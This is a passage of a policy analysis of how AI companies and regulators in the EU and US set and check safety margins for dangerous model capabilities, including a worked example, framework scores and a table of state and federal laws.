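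This would allow two companies that both define a tier as completing all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack, "The Last Ones", to set margins of 3 steps and 12 steps and each call its margin appropriate. If both had a model that averaged 22 steps, the first could treat its model as below the tier, while the second would have to strengthen its safeguards.

The AI Office could still use evidence to challenge the narrower margin. Claude Mythos Preview also averaged 22 steps but sometimes finished the whole attack, so a margin of 3 steps would have been far too small. The word "appropriate" lets the company choose the size of the margin first, but a regulator with good data on past mistakes could show that some choices are indefensible.

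### What a company would have to write

A convincing justification would give a figure for each source of uncertainty and the evidence behind it. Suppose a company sets its cyberattack tier at a time horizon of 24 hours, and its model scores 5 hours. The numbers in the table are invented.

| What the company allows for | Factor | Evidence it could give | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | none | its own tests | 5 hours |
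| Ability the testers missed | 2 | retests of its older models with newer methods | 10 hours |
| Gains before the next report in six months | 1.5 | past improvement of released models | 15 hours |

The tier's threshold is 1.6 times the estimate, which leaves a margin for surprises. With these factors, the company should act as soon as any model scores 8 hours, a third of the threshold.

The result depends on the factor for missed ability. In AISI's cyber tests, a larger token limit alone raised the horizon of the strongest models about sevenfold. If the company's tests had missed that much, the estimate would be 52.5 hours, more than twice the tier. The company would therefore have to show that its tests already used large token limits, good tools and many attempts. The code lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as something a margin should take into account, so a company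 that never retests its old models will lack some of the best evidence for its figure.

Safeguard failures need a separate calculation, because a broken filter can't be expressed as extra hours on this scale. By the rule of three, a filter that withstands 3,000 independent attacks could still let through up to one in 1,000, or 50 in 50,000. A company that wanted a twofold margin would plan for 100 successful attacks and explain how it would detect them and what harm they could do before they were detected.

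It would end by listing the conditions under which the argument no longer holds. In this example, these would include a new method that raises the horizon by a factor of more than 1.6, theft of the model, and a jailbreak that works across many requests.

The AI Office could partly check such a report. The company must describe how it elicited the model's abilities and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. It must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples may reveal a badly designed prompt or a test that cut the model off early, but they can't show how often a rare success occurs.

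### What companies publish

The public documents contain much less than this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises the framework the company uses to comply with the EU code and California law, accepts that a single round of elicitation gives a "lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" and says the company will "incorporate appropriate safety margins". The only example it gives is that OpenAI treats a model as past a threshold when the company can't rule this out. It gives no figure for how much hidden ability OpenAI considers plausible.

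OpenAI's top tier for cyberattacks has essentially the same definition as the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy, and GPT-6 Astra has already met that threshold. Measure 4.1 requires a tier that the model hasn't reached, and OpenAI no longer has one for cyberattacks unless it has since added a higher tier. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so a revision may be coming. For harmful manipulation, the public summary defines no tiers and describes the company's approach as exploratory, so there is no tier from which to measure a margin.

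The AI Office may know more than the public because companies must give it their full frameworks but can remove sensitive details from the published summaries. No public framework, standard or model report from 2026 appears to give a numerical margin under the code, so Anthropic's abandoned sixfold buffer was more specific than anything published under it.

Companies can find little guidance on how to word a commitment to safety margins. METR maintains a free template for safety frameworks, and the METR (2025) version draws mainly on the EU code. An older version, based on a draft of the code, has companies promise "appropriate safety margins to account for uncertainty" but gives no size or method for choosing one. METR intended this wording as an example for companies to adapt, and copying it unchanged would not satisfy the requirement it restates.

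*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that companies' handling of safety margins is part of a wider weakness in their frameworks. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly.

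| Score | Median company | Best score on each criterion combined |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 18% | 54% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation, which includes thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, which should be the basis for a safety margin. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 39% on risk analysis.

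These scores measure what companies promised in writing, and the researchers acknowledge that actual practice may be better or worse. The scores date from December 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy the researchers assessed. By July 2026 it had reached version 3.4, according to Anthropic's policy page.

Signing the code does not guarantee good practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral last of the companies it graded. It also gave failing grades to xAI, which signed the safety chapter, and to China's DeepSeek.

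### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests of a model, restrict access to the EU market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

So far the AI Office has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for companies whose models pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents and how they had changed their risk assessments in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The question about risk assessments is directly relevant to safety margins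 because an incident that surprised a company is evidence that its previous allowance for uncertainty was too small.

An open letter summarised in the same newsletter objects that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify them. To check a company's allowance for abilities its tests missed, for example, the AI Office would need to elicit more from the model than the company did, which takes skilled staff, computing power and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

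Even accurate reports may be hard to compare. GovAI found that companies' biological tests differ in their methods, baselines and formats. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the deeper problem is hidden judgments, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies' choices visible without dictating them. This approach would suit safety margins well, because regulators don't yet know enough to impose a single number but could require every company to state its own margin in a common form.

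### Disclosure in the United States

American state laws are further from requiring a margin. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) praises the law for leaving companies flexibility in how they carry out safety measures, and says it stops them from quietly abandoning their commitments.

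The law may also discourage precise commitments. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If it publishes a sixfold margin and leaves only a fivefold one, anyone with access to the figures can see the breach, whereas a violation is much harder to prove if the framework only promises an "appropriate" margin. The EU code has less of this problem because companies must give the AI Office details that they don't have to publish.

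New York's RAISE Act also relies on published frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three federal proposals that go further, though none had become law by early December.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements or powers |
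|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | in force | published framework, incident reports |
| RAISE Act (New York) | starts January 2027 | published framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | starts January 2027 | annual independent audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | proposed | government could block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (federal) | proposed | government approval before release |
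| SAFE AI Act (federal) | discussion draft | government evaluators inside companies, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The state laws mainly require disclosure and, in Illinois, auditing. An auditor can check whether a company kept to a safety margin only if the company promised one.

The federal bills could lead to a required margin indirectly. A regulator that has to approve each model could refuse whenever the developer can't rule out a dangerous ability. A limit on how fast capabilities grow would make any margin last longer. If METR's time horizon doubled every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, a threefold buffer would cover more than 11 months of progress instead of less than six.

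### A restriction without a published reason

The US government has already restricted models without such a law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had called for voluntary early access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

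Withdrawing a model is the widest safety margin a government can impose on its use, because it protects against misuse by the public no matter how much the tests missed. It doesn't protect against theft or what the model might do inside the company. It also blocks every legitimate use, in this case for 19 days.

The public can't tell whether that was justified. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information (2026). Officials may have seen the models do something dangerous, or may only have been unable to rule it out. It is also unclear whether they lifted the restriction because new tests had reduced the doubt, because Anthropic had added safeguards, or because the restriction had become too burdensome.
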